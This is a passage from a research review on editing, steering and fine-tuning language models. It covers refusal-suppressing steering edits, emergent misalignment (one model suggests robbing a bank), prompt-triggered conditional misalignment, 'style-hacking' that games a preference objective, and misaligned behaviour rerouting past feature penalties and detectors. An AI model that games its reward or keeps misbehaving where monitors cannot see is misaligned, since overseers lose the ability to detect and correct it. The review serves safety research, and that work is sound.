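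It's less clear that the advantage comes from editing weights. Another method, AUSteer, steers only selected activation units at run time. In Llama-2-7B it reached 77.2% safety with 30.2% accuracy on unrelated tasks, which is much closer to Steer2Edit's results than steering the whole stream usually gets. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the form of the edit from the effect of the choice of components. Editing only selected components wasn't always necessary either. Spreading the truthfulness edit over all components reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks to zero in Llama-3-8B, but in Gemma-2-2B it did slightly better than the sparse edit on both measures.

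### Whether the edit survives further training

Developers often fine-tune a model that someone else has already edited. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, note that even harmless training data can partly undo behaviours a model acquired earlier. Glass and colleagues tested this for embedded steering, in work they first presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop as *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*

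They edited five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit amplified brevity, and the other suppressed the models' tendency to refuse requests. Both worked well at first. When asked to be brief, the models' average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and their refusal rate fell from 0.90 to 0.06. The researchers then trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised training used about 262,000 general question-and-answer examples, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. Reinforcement training rewarded answers that a separate model scored highly. They measured how much of the edit's effect remained:

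$$P = \frac{\text{base} - \text{after training}}{\text{base} - \text{edited}}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 0.96 before the edit, 0.01 after it and 0.51 after supervised training, so $P$, the fraction of the edit's effect that remained, is 0.45/0.95, or 0.47.

| Model | Refusal, supervised | Refusal, reinforcement | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
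| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Glass and colleagues attribute the fading to training data that contradicts the edit. The supervised data contained some refusals but little that encouraged long answers, and on average the refusal edit faded much more than the brevity edit. However, SOLAR lost its brevity completely on the same data, and Qwen lost most of it, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also didn't test it directly by varying the share of contradictory examples.

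Reinforcement training ran for fewer than half as many steps as supervised training, with a learning rate ten times lower and different data, so the table doesn't show that it is gentler in general. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method. The supervised brevity scores are also hard to interpret because two models gave shorter answers after training than with the edit alone, which suggests that the training data encouraged short answers. The researchers trained unedited models as a control for refusal under supervised training and for brevity under reinforcement training, but report no such control for brevity under supervised training.

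They then looked at the weights to see whether training had reversed the edit. Let $E$ be the change that the edit made to the weights, and $U$ the change that training made afterwards. The share of the edit that training reversed is

$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

where $\langle U, E\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the edit changed two weights by (−2, 0) and training then changed them by (0.02, 1), the reversal is 0.04/4, or 1%. Across all 20 combinations of model, edit and training, it never exceeded 0.79%, even in SOLAR, where refusals had returned completely.

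This result is less surprising given how little training changed the weights. In the models where the edit had removed the direction completely, training restored less than 2% of the original strength along $d$ in any form, so it couldn't have reversed more than 2% of the edit. It is more surprising that such small changes brought back so much of the behaviour. Glass and colleagues conclude that the behaviour returned by another route, but they didn't trace that route or test whether steering along the same direction again would still work.

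Finding the edit still present in the weights is no evidence that it still works. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. They also recommend steering at run time where possible, because a developer can then recalculate the direction for the new model.

### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Edits to facts also fade. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. Most of their results concern two editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT can change thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit adds a constraint to protect other knowledge. If the columns of $K_0$ are inputs associated with that knowledge, the edit $\Delta W$ must satisfy $\Delta W K_0 = 0$, so the matrix gives the same outputs for those inputs as before.

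The table shows how often a model gave the new answer after 10,000 edits, before and after fine-tuning on unrelated commonsense questions.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
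| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

AlphaEdit lost more percentage points than MEMIT in five of the six comparisons, but it sometimes started much higher, so it isn't always the worse choice. After full fine-tuning of Llama 2, more of AlphaEdit's facts remained than MEMIT's. Full fine-tuning did far more damage than LoRA in Llama 2 and far less in GPT-J, so the table doesn't support a general rule about which is safer.

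Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because its edits use directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, so later training can overwrite them without increasing the training loss. This is plausible but untested. However, plain gradient descent changes a matrix's response only to inputs like those in the training data, so it should not affect an edit in a completely unused direction.

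As with embedded steering, a model that loses an edit often doesn't return to its original state. One edit changed the model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the shift caused by editing.

An obvious way to protect edited facts is to freeze the layers that contain them and train only the others. Cheng and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. This time, they counted an edit as successful if the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

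| Layers trained | Successful edits | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.8% |
| All layers | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| Edited layers only | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| Other layers only | 60.3% | 72.5% |

Training only the other layers destroyed more edits than training every layer. The size of this difference is doubtful, because Cheng and colleagues also report success rates of 52.4% with LoRA and 56.9% with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, for what appears to be the same all-layer setup. Those figures would eliminate the difference. But the fall from 100% to 60.3% doesn't depend on that comparison. About 40% of the edits failed even though every weight that the edit had changed kept exactly its edited value.

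## Constraining features while the model is trained

Freezing the edited weights didn't protect the edited facts in Llama 2, because training the other layers changed the model's answers. Another approach lets the weights change but restricts how training can change particular features. Researchers have mostly tried this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

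### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, then trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and found misalignment in every case. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on good advice in the same subjects did not cause misalignment. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch by reading the training data.

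Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment when a grader rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written example of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may be drawing on a representation the model already has.

### Persona features

To find that representation, they compared SAE activations before and after fine-tuning, a method they call model diffing. Their SAE had 2.1 million features at GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned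 models in the opposite direction along these features reduced their misalignment.

The strongest of the 10 is a "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and also responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Several others concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many such characters from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning strengthens one of these characters because that makes the bad examples easier to predict, and the model also picks up the character's other habits.

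The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature's activation had already risen substantially, although measured misalignment was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

The word "control" in the paper's title fairly describes the steering results, but no single feature explains the whole effect. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, though steering with other features did increase factual errors. No one feature produced the same mixtures of bad behaviour as the fine-tuned models. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for, and it was easy to detect.

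The misalignment from insecure code was also easy to reverse. It had almost disappeared after 35 training steps on correct code, with four examples per step. Training on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. A developer who notices this kind of misalignment may therefore need little more than brief retraining. Constraining features is more useful when nobody notices the misalignment, for instance when a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data.

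### Removing a direction or supplying it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes unwanted directions from a model's activations during training. It applies the ablation formula at every step, so the model can't reduce its error by using those directions. It stops applying the formula after training.

Preventative steering adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as a use for persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or evil. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compute the evil vector $e$ as the difference in mean activations between the model's answers to the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one. They add a multiple of $e$ to the activations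 at one layer during fine-tuning, but not afterwards.

Steering a model toward evil during fine-tuning can prevent it from becoming evil, because the weights no longer need to change to produce that activation. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to predict when the activation along $e$ is 3, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they supplied the 3. If the software supplies it instead, training doesn't need to change the weights in this respect, and the activation returns to 0 when steering stops. If the software supplies 5, training changes the weights to contribute −2, which leaves the finished model further from the trait than it was at the start.

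In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, preventative steering was very effective against emergent misalignment in supervised training, and the models' answers remained coherent. But it also made it harder for the models to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, and under reinforcement learning it could stop them from learning the task at all.

The alternatives had problems too. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea in words, by putting "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in the system prompt during training. It worked well in a model with 32 billion parameters but less well in one with 7 billion. Penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from the original model's, prevented misalignment but interfered with learning an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. The best method overall, which requires no access to features, was to add ordinary, harmless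 examples to the training data, choosing those that an aligned model predicted much better than several misaligned models did.

Preventative steering can also have side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination (confident false statements) while adding the hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then tested the fine-tuned models without steering. The table compares models trained at strengths 0 and 3.

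| Model | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector did much more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. That side effect was welcome here, though it may only have undone some of the damage from the training data, which seems to have weakened refusals by itself. MMLU accuracy again barely changed, varying by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths for any one model and trait.

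The sycophancy vector had smaller effects on safety, and their direction varied by benchmark. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 48% of harmful HarmBench requests both with and without preventative steering, but its compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest, another set of prompts, rose from 42% to 59% with steering. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and give no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

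### How BLOCK-EM finds the features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalises the model during training if it changes certain features in the direction associated with misalignment. The method neither adds nor removes a direction. Most of the work is in choosing those features, which requires two models. The base model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the misaligned model is the same model after fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice.

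First, they run both models on the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used. For each of about 131,000 SAE features at layer 20, they calculate

$$\Delta_k = \text{average activation}_{\text{misaligned}} - \text{average activation}_{\text{base}}$$

They keep the 250 features that increased most and the 250 that decreased most. This shows only which features changed along with the behaviour, not which ones cause it.

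The second step is induce-and-repair screening. For each candidate, they steer the base model in the direction in which fine-tuning moved the feature, to see whether this induces misalignment. They then steer the misaligned model the other way, to see whether this repairs it. If $M$ is the share of misaligned answers, the feature's score is

$$\left[M(\text{base, steered}) - M(\text{base})\right] + \left[M(\text{misaligned}) - M(\text{misaligned, steered})\right]$$

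If steering with a feature raises misaligned answers from 0% to 15% in the base model and lowers them from 40% to 30% in the misaligned model, the feature scores 25 points (15 + 10). Up to 80 features go through to the last step.

This second step uses fixed steering strengths, which can underrate features that need a stronger or weaker push. In the third step, the researchers therefore try a range of strengths for each remaining feature and use the strongest one that keeps incoherent answers to 10% or less. They rank the features again and keep 20. For the set in their main experiments, they first discarded any feature that couldn't both induce and repair misalignment, then ranked the rest by repair alone. They report that this made no meaningful difference compared with ranking by the combined score.

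Testing in both directions is stricter than most of the selection methods described so far. A feature that only induces misalignment might do so in a way that fine-tuning never uses. If suppressing the feature also repairs the fine-tuned model, that is much better evidence that the model's misalignment depends on it. But both tests use steering, so they can't show that the 20 features are the only ones involved.

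### The one-sided penalty

Let $K^+$ be the selected features that increased in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ those that decreased. During the new fine-tuning run, a frozen copy of the base model processes the same text as the model in training. For feature $k$ at a given token, let $a_k$ be the activation in the model being trained and $a_k^{\text{base}}$ the activation in the frozen copy. The penalty at that token is

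$$\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(a_k - a_k^{\text{base}},\, 0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(a_k^{\text{base}} - a_k,\, 0)^2$$

The full penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$, is the average of this over the training examples and the tokens of their answers. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

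If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 2 in the frozen copy and 5 in the model being trained, it adds $(5-2)^2 = 9$ to the penalty for that token. If its activation in the model being trained is 1, it adds nothing, because it has moved away from misalignment. A feature in $K^-$ that falls from 4 to 1 also adds 9, but one that rises adds nothing. Unselected features can change freely unless this also changes the selected ones.

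### Results after one epoch

The model has to learn to give the kind of bad financial advice found in its training data without becoming misaligned on other subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested misalignment on 29 prompts that they hadn't used to choose the features, with two other language models as judges.

After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the model trained without the penalty gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 0% for the base model. At $\lambda$ = 1,000, misalignment fell to 21% with negligible incoherence, and the model gave bad financial advice about as often as before. At $\lambda$ = 100,000, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

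Some of this incoherence seems to come from the layers after layer 20. The penalty's gradient doesn't reach them, so they can adapt to the training data without constraint. With those layers frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its normal level, even at $\lambda$ = 50,000.

The researchers also penalised the same 20 features, found using financial advice, when they fine-tuned models on six other kinds of bad example: insecure code and bad advice on health, careers, law, education and cars. At $\lambda$ = 13,000, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. This is good evidence that different kinds of bad data produce misalignment partly through the same features, as Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-4o.

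Penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment at all. This is a fairly weak control, because most SAE features are inactive on any given text, and penalising features that never activate would do nothing. A tougher comparison penalised the 20 features whose activations had changed most, without any steering tests. This reduced misalignment somewhat but did much worse than the full procedure, so the induce-and-repair screening evidently matters. Keeping the same 20 features but shuffling their assignment to $K^+$ and $K^-$ made the penalty substantially less effective, so the signs matter too.

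In tests with 1 to 20 penalised features, misalignment fell sharply when the set grew from 10 to about 13, but penalising only the three added features had little effect. Misalignment seems to depend on a group of features rather than a few critical ones. A set of 42 features did better still, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. The reported reduction in misalignment ranges from 95% to 98%, and the improvement on the narrow task is about 25% in one place and 40% in another.

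Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, a KL penalty and ordinary steering after training. At similar levels of performance on the narrow task, BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than any of them. The comparison probably disadvantages preventative steering, which Kaczér and colleagues found also makes narrow bad behaviour harder to learn. It also leaves out concept ablation fine-tuning and the data-mixing method that did best in Kaczér and colleagues' study, so it's unclear whether BLOCK-EM is the best option. Misalignment also gradually returned when training with BLOCK-EM continued for longer.

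### Training an adapter to steer features

Features can also help to show what training teaches a model. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, freeze the model and train a small adapter that steers its SAE features. They call the method Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). The adapter reads the activation $x$ at one layer and calculates a steering value for every feature:

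$$v = \text{sign}(W_a x + b_a)\,\max\left(|W_a x + b_a| - \tau,\, 0\right)$$

Training sets the matrix $W_a$, the bias $b_a$ and the thresholds $\tau$. If the values before thresholding are 0.9, −0.7 and 0.2, and each threshold is 0.5, the results are 0.4, −0.2 and 0, so the adapter amplifies the first feature, suppresses the second and leaves the third unchanged. The SAE's decoder converts $v$ into a vector that is added to $x$. Unlike in ordinary steering, this vector is different for each token.

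The adapter learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, one better than the other. Its loss is low when the model gives the better answer an average log-probability per token that is higher than the worse answer's by some margin. Because the adapter can affect the model only through SAE features, researchers can see which features it uses.

Ferrao and colleagues used another language model to sort the features by their labels. Alignment features concern ideas such as honesty, ethics and safety, while style features concern things like punctuation, lists and formatting. They then switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the loss on the preference data.

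| What they switched off | Loss, Gemma-2-2B | Loss, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Changes to both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| The whole adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |

In the smaller model, style features accounted for more than half of the adapter's improvement and alignment features for almost none. The pattern was weaker in the larger model, where switching off both groups together did considerably more damage than the effects of switching off each one separately would suggest. Ferrao and colleagues call this reliance on style features "style-hacking", because the adapter satisfies the training objective by changing how answers are presented instead of improving their content.

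It is much less certain that ordinary preference training does the same, because the adapter badly damaged both models' performance. Accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell from 53.5% to 7.1% in the smaller model and from 75.7% to zero in the larger one. In a comparison of open-ended answers, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. A Gemma-2-9B model with all its weights trained on the same objective still scored 77.8% on GSM8K, so it must have learned something rather different. The adapter also works at only one layer and can use only features already in the SAE.

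Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that couldn't change style features. Scores on TruthfulQA rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the larger one. The larger model's win rate recovered to only 5.6%, so style features were at most part of the problem.

### Using internal signals as a reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire use a model's activations to decide what training should reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) and use it to try to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The "features" are the outputs of probes, not SAE features.

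Checking factual claims during reinforcement learning is expensive, because a capable model has to search the web for each one. The researchers instead have Gemini 2.5 Pro check a large set of Gemma's answers once, then train probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. If the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a response that keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes grade these responses, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by two scores from the original Gemma, for whether the response is legible and on topic.

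Calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

They report 58% fewer hallucinations than with the original model. But this figure describes the trained model together with a checking system that continues to run while the model answers, generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and choosing the one with the highest grade. The reduction has three parts:

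- **10%** comes from the trained model producing fewer hallucinations by itself.
- **35%** comes from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model writes it, which makes later claims more accurate.
- **13%** comes from fixing or retracting the flagged claims themselves.

If a developer releases the trained weights without the checking system, only the first part remains. Some of the second part doesn't require training. Inserting corrections into the original model's answers gives a 24.9% reduction of this kind, according to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work. The checking system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and it failed to deal properly with 42% of those it caught.

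Without the checking system, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it isn't simply saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini provided the probe labels and did the final evaluation, so any consistent mistakes could affect both, but the researchers also audited its verdicts by hand.

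Researchers disagree about whether training against internal signals like these teaches a model to evade them. Prasad and colleagues try to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text. The trained model can then earn a higher reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. After training, they ran the same probes on the trained model's activations and found that the corrections and retractions selected this way were as good as those selected using the frozen copy. They acknowledge that this might change with further optimisation.

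## How a suppressed behaviour returns by another route

Tests of an edit tend to cover the same features, weights or inputs as the edit, so they can miss a behaviour that continues through a hidden channel, an internal route that neither the edit nor the tests cover. SOLAR-10.7B is a likely example. An edit suppressed its refusals, but they returned in full after further training that reversed less than 1% of the edit.

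There are four places to look for a hidden channel:

| Hidden channel | What the edit or test covers | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Other features in the same layer | A few directions at one layer | Other directions at that layer produce the behaviour |
| Other layers | One layer | Earlier or later layers produce it |
| Inputs the edit never covered | Certain kinds of prompt | It appears on other kinds |
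| Activations that no longer trigger a detector | Whatever the detector responds to | The behaviour continues while the detector reports nothing |

A check on one of these routes can easily miss the others. Searching a layer for new features won't reveal a problem that appears only on untested prompts. Testing more prompts may expose the problem, but it won't show which layer is responsible.

### Why training finds these routes

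Training doesn't set out to get around an edit. It changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss, and a penalty on one feature leaves in place the reward for the behaviour that the feature was producing. A small example shows how this can make an edit look successful at first. Suppose the training examples are easiest to predict when a behaviour has a strength of 3, and two features contribute to it. One has activation $u$, and the other has activation $v$ but only a tenth of the effect. Training penalises only $u$, so it minimises

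$$(3 - u - 0.1v)^2 + 9u^2$$

Both activations start at 0. At first training mostly changes $u$, which has the larger effect on the error, but the penalty holds it at about 0.3. The behaviour is now at a tenth of its full strength, and a developer who stopped here would think the penalty had worked. But the error is still large, and increasing $v$ reduces it without adding to the penalty. If training continues long enough, $v$ reaches 30 and $u$ falls back to 0, so the behaviour is at full strength and the penalty is zero.

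Emergent misalignment is a less direct case, because the BLOCK-EM training data reward bad financial advice, not misalignment on other subjects. General misalignment presumably develops because it makes the bad advice easier to predict, but a model could in principle learn to give the advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. An edit is more likely to last when such an acceptable alternative exists, because it only has to make training favour the alternative over the unwanted solution.

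Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives an example without such an alternative, in which a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate speech and must talk like a pirate to predict them well. According to the essay, removing the pirate directions from each gradient update fails because the model learns another way to express the style. The essay gives no measurements for this illustration, but the reasoning is the same as in the example with $u$ and $v$.

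### Longer training with BLOCK-EM

The best-studied case of rerouting comes from BLOCK-EM, which penalises 20 SAE features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct if they move in the direction associated with misalignment. The penalty worked over one epoch, but when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. The model they examined most closely, trained for two epochs at $\lambda$ = 3,000, gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time, compared with 40% after one epoch without any penalty. The two runs used different learning-rate schedules, so the comparison is rough, but the penalty had clearly lost much of its effect.

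The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the model's misalignment did not come from the 20 features moving past the limit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the features drifted. The SAE's dictionary stays fixed while the model changes, so a feature that once contributed to misalignment might no longer do so. Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked how well the SAE reconstructed layer 20's activations as training went on, and found that reconstruction stayed accurate. They also cite earlier work in which SAE features often kept their function when a base model became an instruction-tuned one. This is fairly weak evidence against drift, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately even if later layers have started to use one of its features differently. A more direct test would be to steer the two-epoch model with the original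 20 features and see whether this still reduced misalignment. The researchers instead reused the features' steering scores from before the penalised training.

Another explanation is that the later layers bypassed the penalty. The penalty's gradient doesn't reach layers 21 to 32, so they could learn to produce misaligned answers from activations that looked acceptable at layer 20. The researchers froze those layers and repeated the longer training, and misalignment still returned. Changes to the later layers are therefore not necessary for misalignment to return, although they might contribute when those layers are trained.

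Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried putting the penalty at the last layer, layer 32, so that no later layers could bypass it. Using a new set of features for that layer, they found that the penalty worked much less well than at layer 20. Their SAE for layer 32 came from a slightly different version of the model, which may explain some of the difference.

The last explanation is that the 20 features didn't cover every direction at layer 20 that can lead to misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used activation patching in two ways to find out whether the signal was already present at that layer. They first replaced the activations of the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time, with those of the base model, and then let the two-epoch model answer normally. Replacing them in early layers reduced misalignment more than replacing them in late ones. They rightly call this weak evidence, because a patch at an early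 layer affects everything that later layers compute for those tokens, while a patch at the last layer can hardly affect the answer.

The other patching experiment is much more convincing. As the two-epoch model wrote its answer, the researchers replaced each new token's activation at layer 20 with the base model's activation for the same text. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to 0%. No answers were incoherent and only 2% were refusals. Layers 21 to 32 still had their new weights, so they could not have produced the misalignment without something already present at layer 20. But the patch replaced the whole activation, so it doesn't show which directions carried the signal or whether the signal first arose at layer 20 or earlier.

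To look for those directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their original search, comparing the two-epoch model with the base model. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could still induce and repair misalignment through steering. Their average combined effect was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original features. The penalty had apparently blocked a strong route and left weaker ones open, much like $v$ in the example above.

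They then repeated the longer training with 100 features drawn from both searches. Misalignment was consistently lower than with the original 20, across epochs and penalty strengths. This supports the idea that the original set left gaps. It is less clear that the newly found features filled them, because the new set was also five times as large. In the researchers' one-epoch tests, the size of the set mattered far more than which search its features came from. A set of 100 features from the original search alone would have been a useful control.

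Incomplete coverage is the best supported of the three explanations, and the patching result is the strongest evidence for it. Adding features is only a partial solution, because sufficiently large sets tended to make the model worse at its narrow task, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could destabilise training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest constraining several layers at once or adjusting the penalty's strength during training, but they haven't yet tested either.

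### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

A behaviour can also remain in a model unnoticed because nobody has tried the prompts that bring it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. With each remedy, models could look aligned on the usual test questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the bad training data.

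In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. When they asked the model "How do I make a quick buck?", none of its answers were misaligned. When they added "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were. A message about being bored on a road trip also led to no misaligned answers, but 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

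The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations in different proportions. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, with and without a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string. Without that prompt, misalignment in GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. With the prompt and 20% insecure code, misalignment was 22.3% in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1, a later model.

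These results cast doubt on some remedies that seemed to work in earlier studies. Training on correct code almost eliminated misalignment in Wang and colleagues' study, and mixing in harmless examples was the best method overall in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code could remain misaligned on code-like prompts even after training on 10,000 examples of harmless conversation. The earlier remedies may hold up better, since correct code is closer to the bad data than conversation is, and Kaczér and colleagues chose their harmless examples more carefully, but the usual test questions can't show whether they do.

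The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although measured misalignment was still zero. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when asked for a Python string. These results may be connected if the feature's increased activity was an early sign of misalignment that ordinary questions didn't bring out, but nobody seems to have tested this.

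Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. The prompt used in training became a trigger for misalignment, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The remedies still often made misaligned answers less common, even when the trigger was present.

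Dubiński and colleagues looked only at answers, so their results don't show how the model represents the dependence on the prompt. It is also unclear whether BLOCK-EM leaves conditional misalignment behind, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment with the same general prompts for every kind of training data, and these conditionally misaligned models pass that kind of test.

### Surface compliance in factual edits

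Whether a model gives an edited fact can depend just as much on how someone asks for it. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three editing methods to correct 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One edit was meant to change the model's answer about who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene from Aubert to John Russell Hind.

The usual test of such edits is lenient because the tester supplies the correct beginning of the answer at each step, so the model only has to predict the next token. A stricter test lets the model write the answer itself. Gu and colleagues added a multiple-choice test in which the model chooses between its original answer and the new one, in some versions with "uncertain" as a third option. The table shows how often each model gave or chose the new answer. In the last column, the model had first read a passage supporting its original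 answer.

| Editing method | Answer with help | Answer without help | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when a model gives the new answer but then fails to choose it. A model edited with RLEdit scored 93.6% on the lenient test but chose the new answer in only 41.9% of the multiple-choice questions, not much more than the unedited model. Its probabilities were also misleading, because when it had to answer in its own words, it typically gave the new answer more than a thousand times the probability of the old one.

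The paper calls surface compliance pervasive, but AlphaEdit did much better, scoring as well on multiple choice as on unaided answers. However, it did more damage to other knowledge, and scores on general benchmarks fell as the number of edits increased. The passage supporting the old answer reduced AlphaEdit's score to 5.9%, but a model that follows a document in its prompt over its memory isn't necessarily badly edited.

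Gu and colleagues conclude that the edits often fail to overwrite what the model believes, but they infer this from answers and probabilities and did not examine activations. A model might also do badly on multiple-choice questions because the edit damaged its ability to answer them. The much higher share of "uncertain" answers after RLEdit and UltraEdit would also fit that explanation. In either case, the standard score overestimates what the edit achieved.

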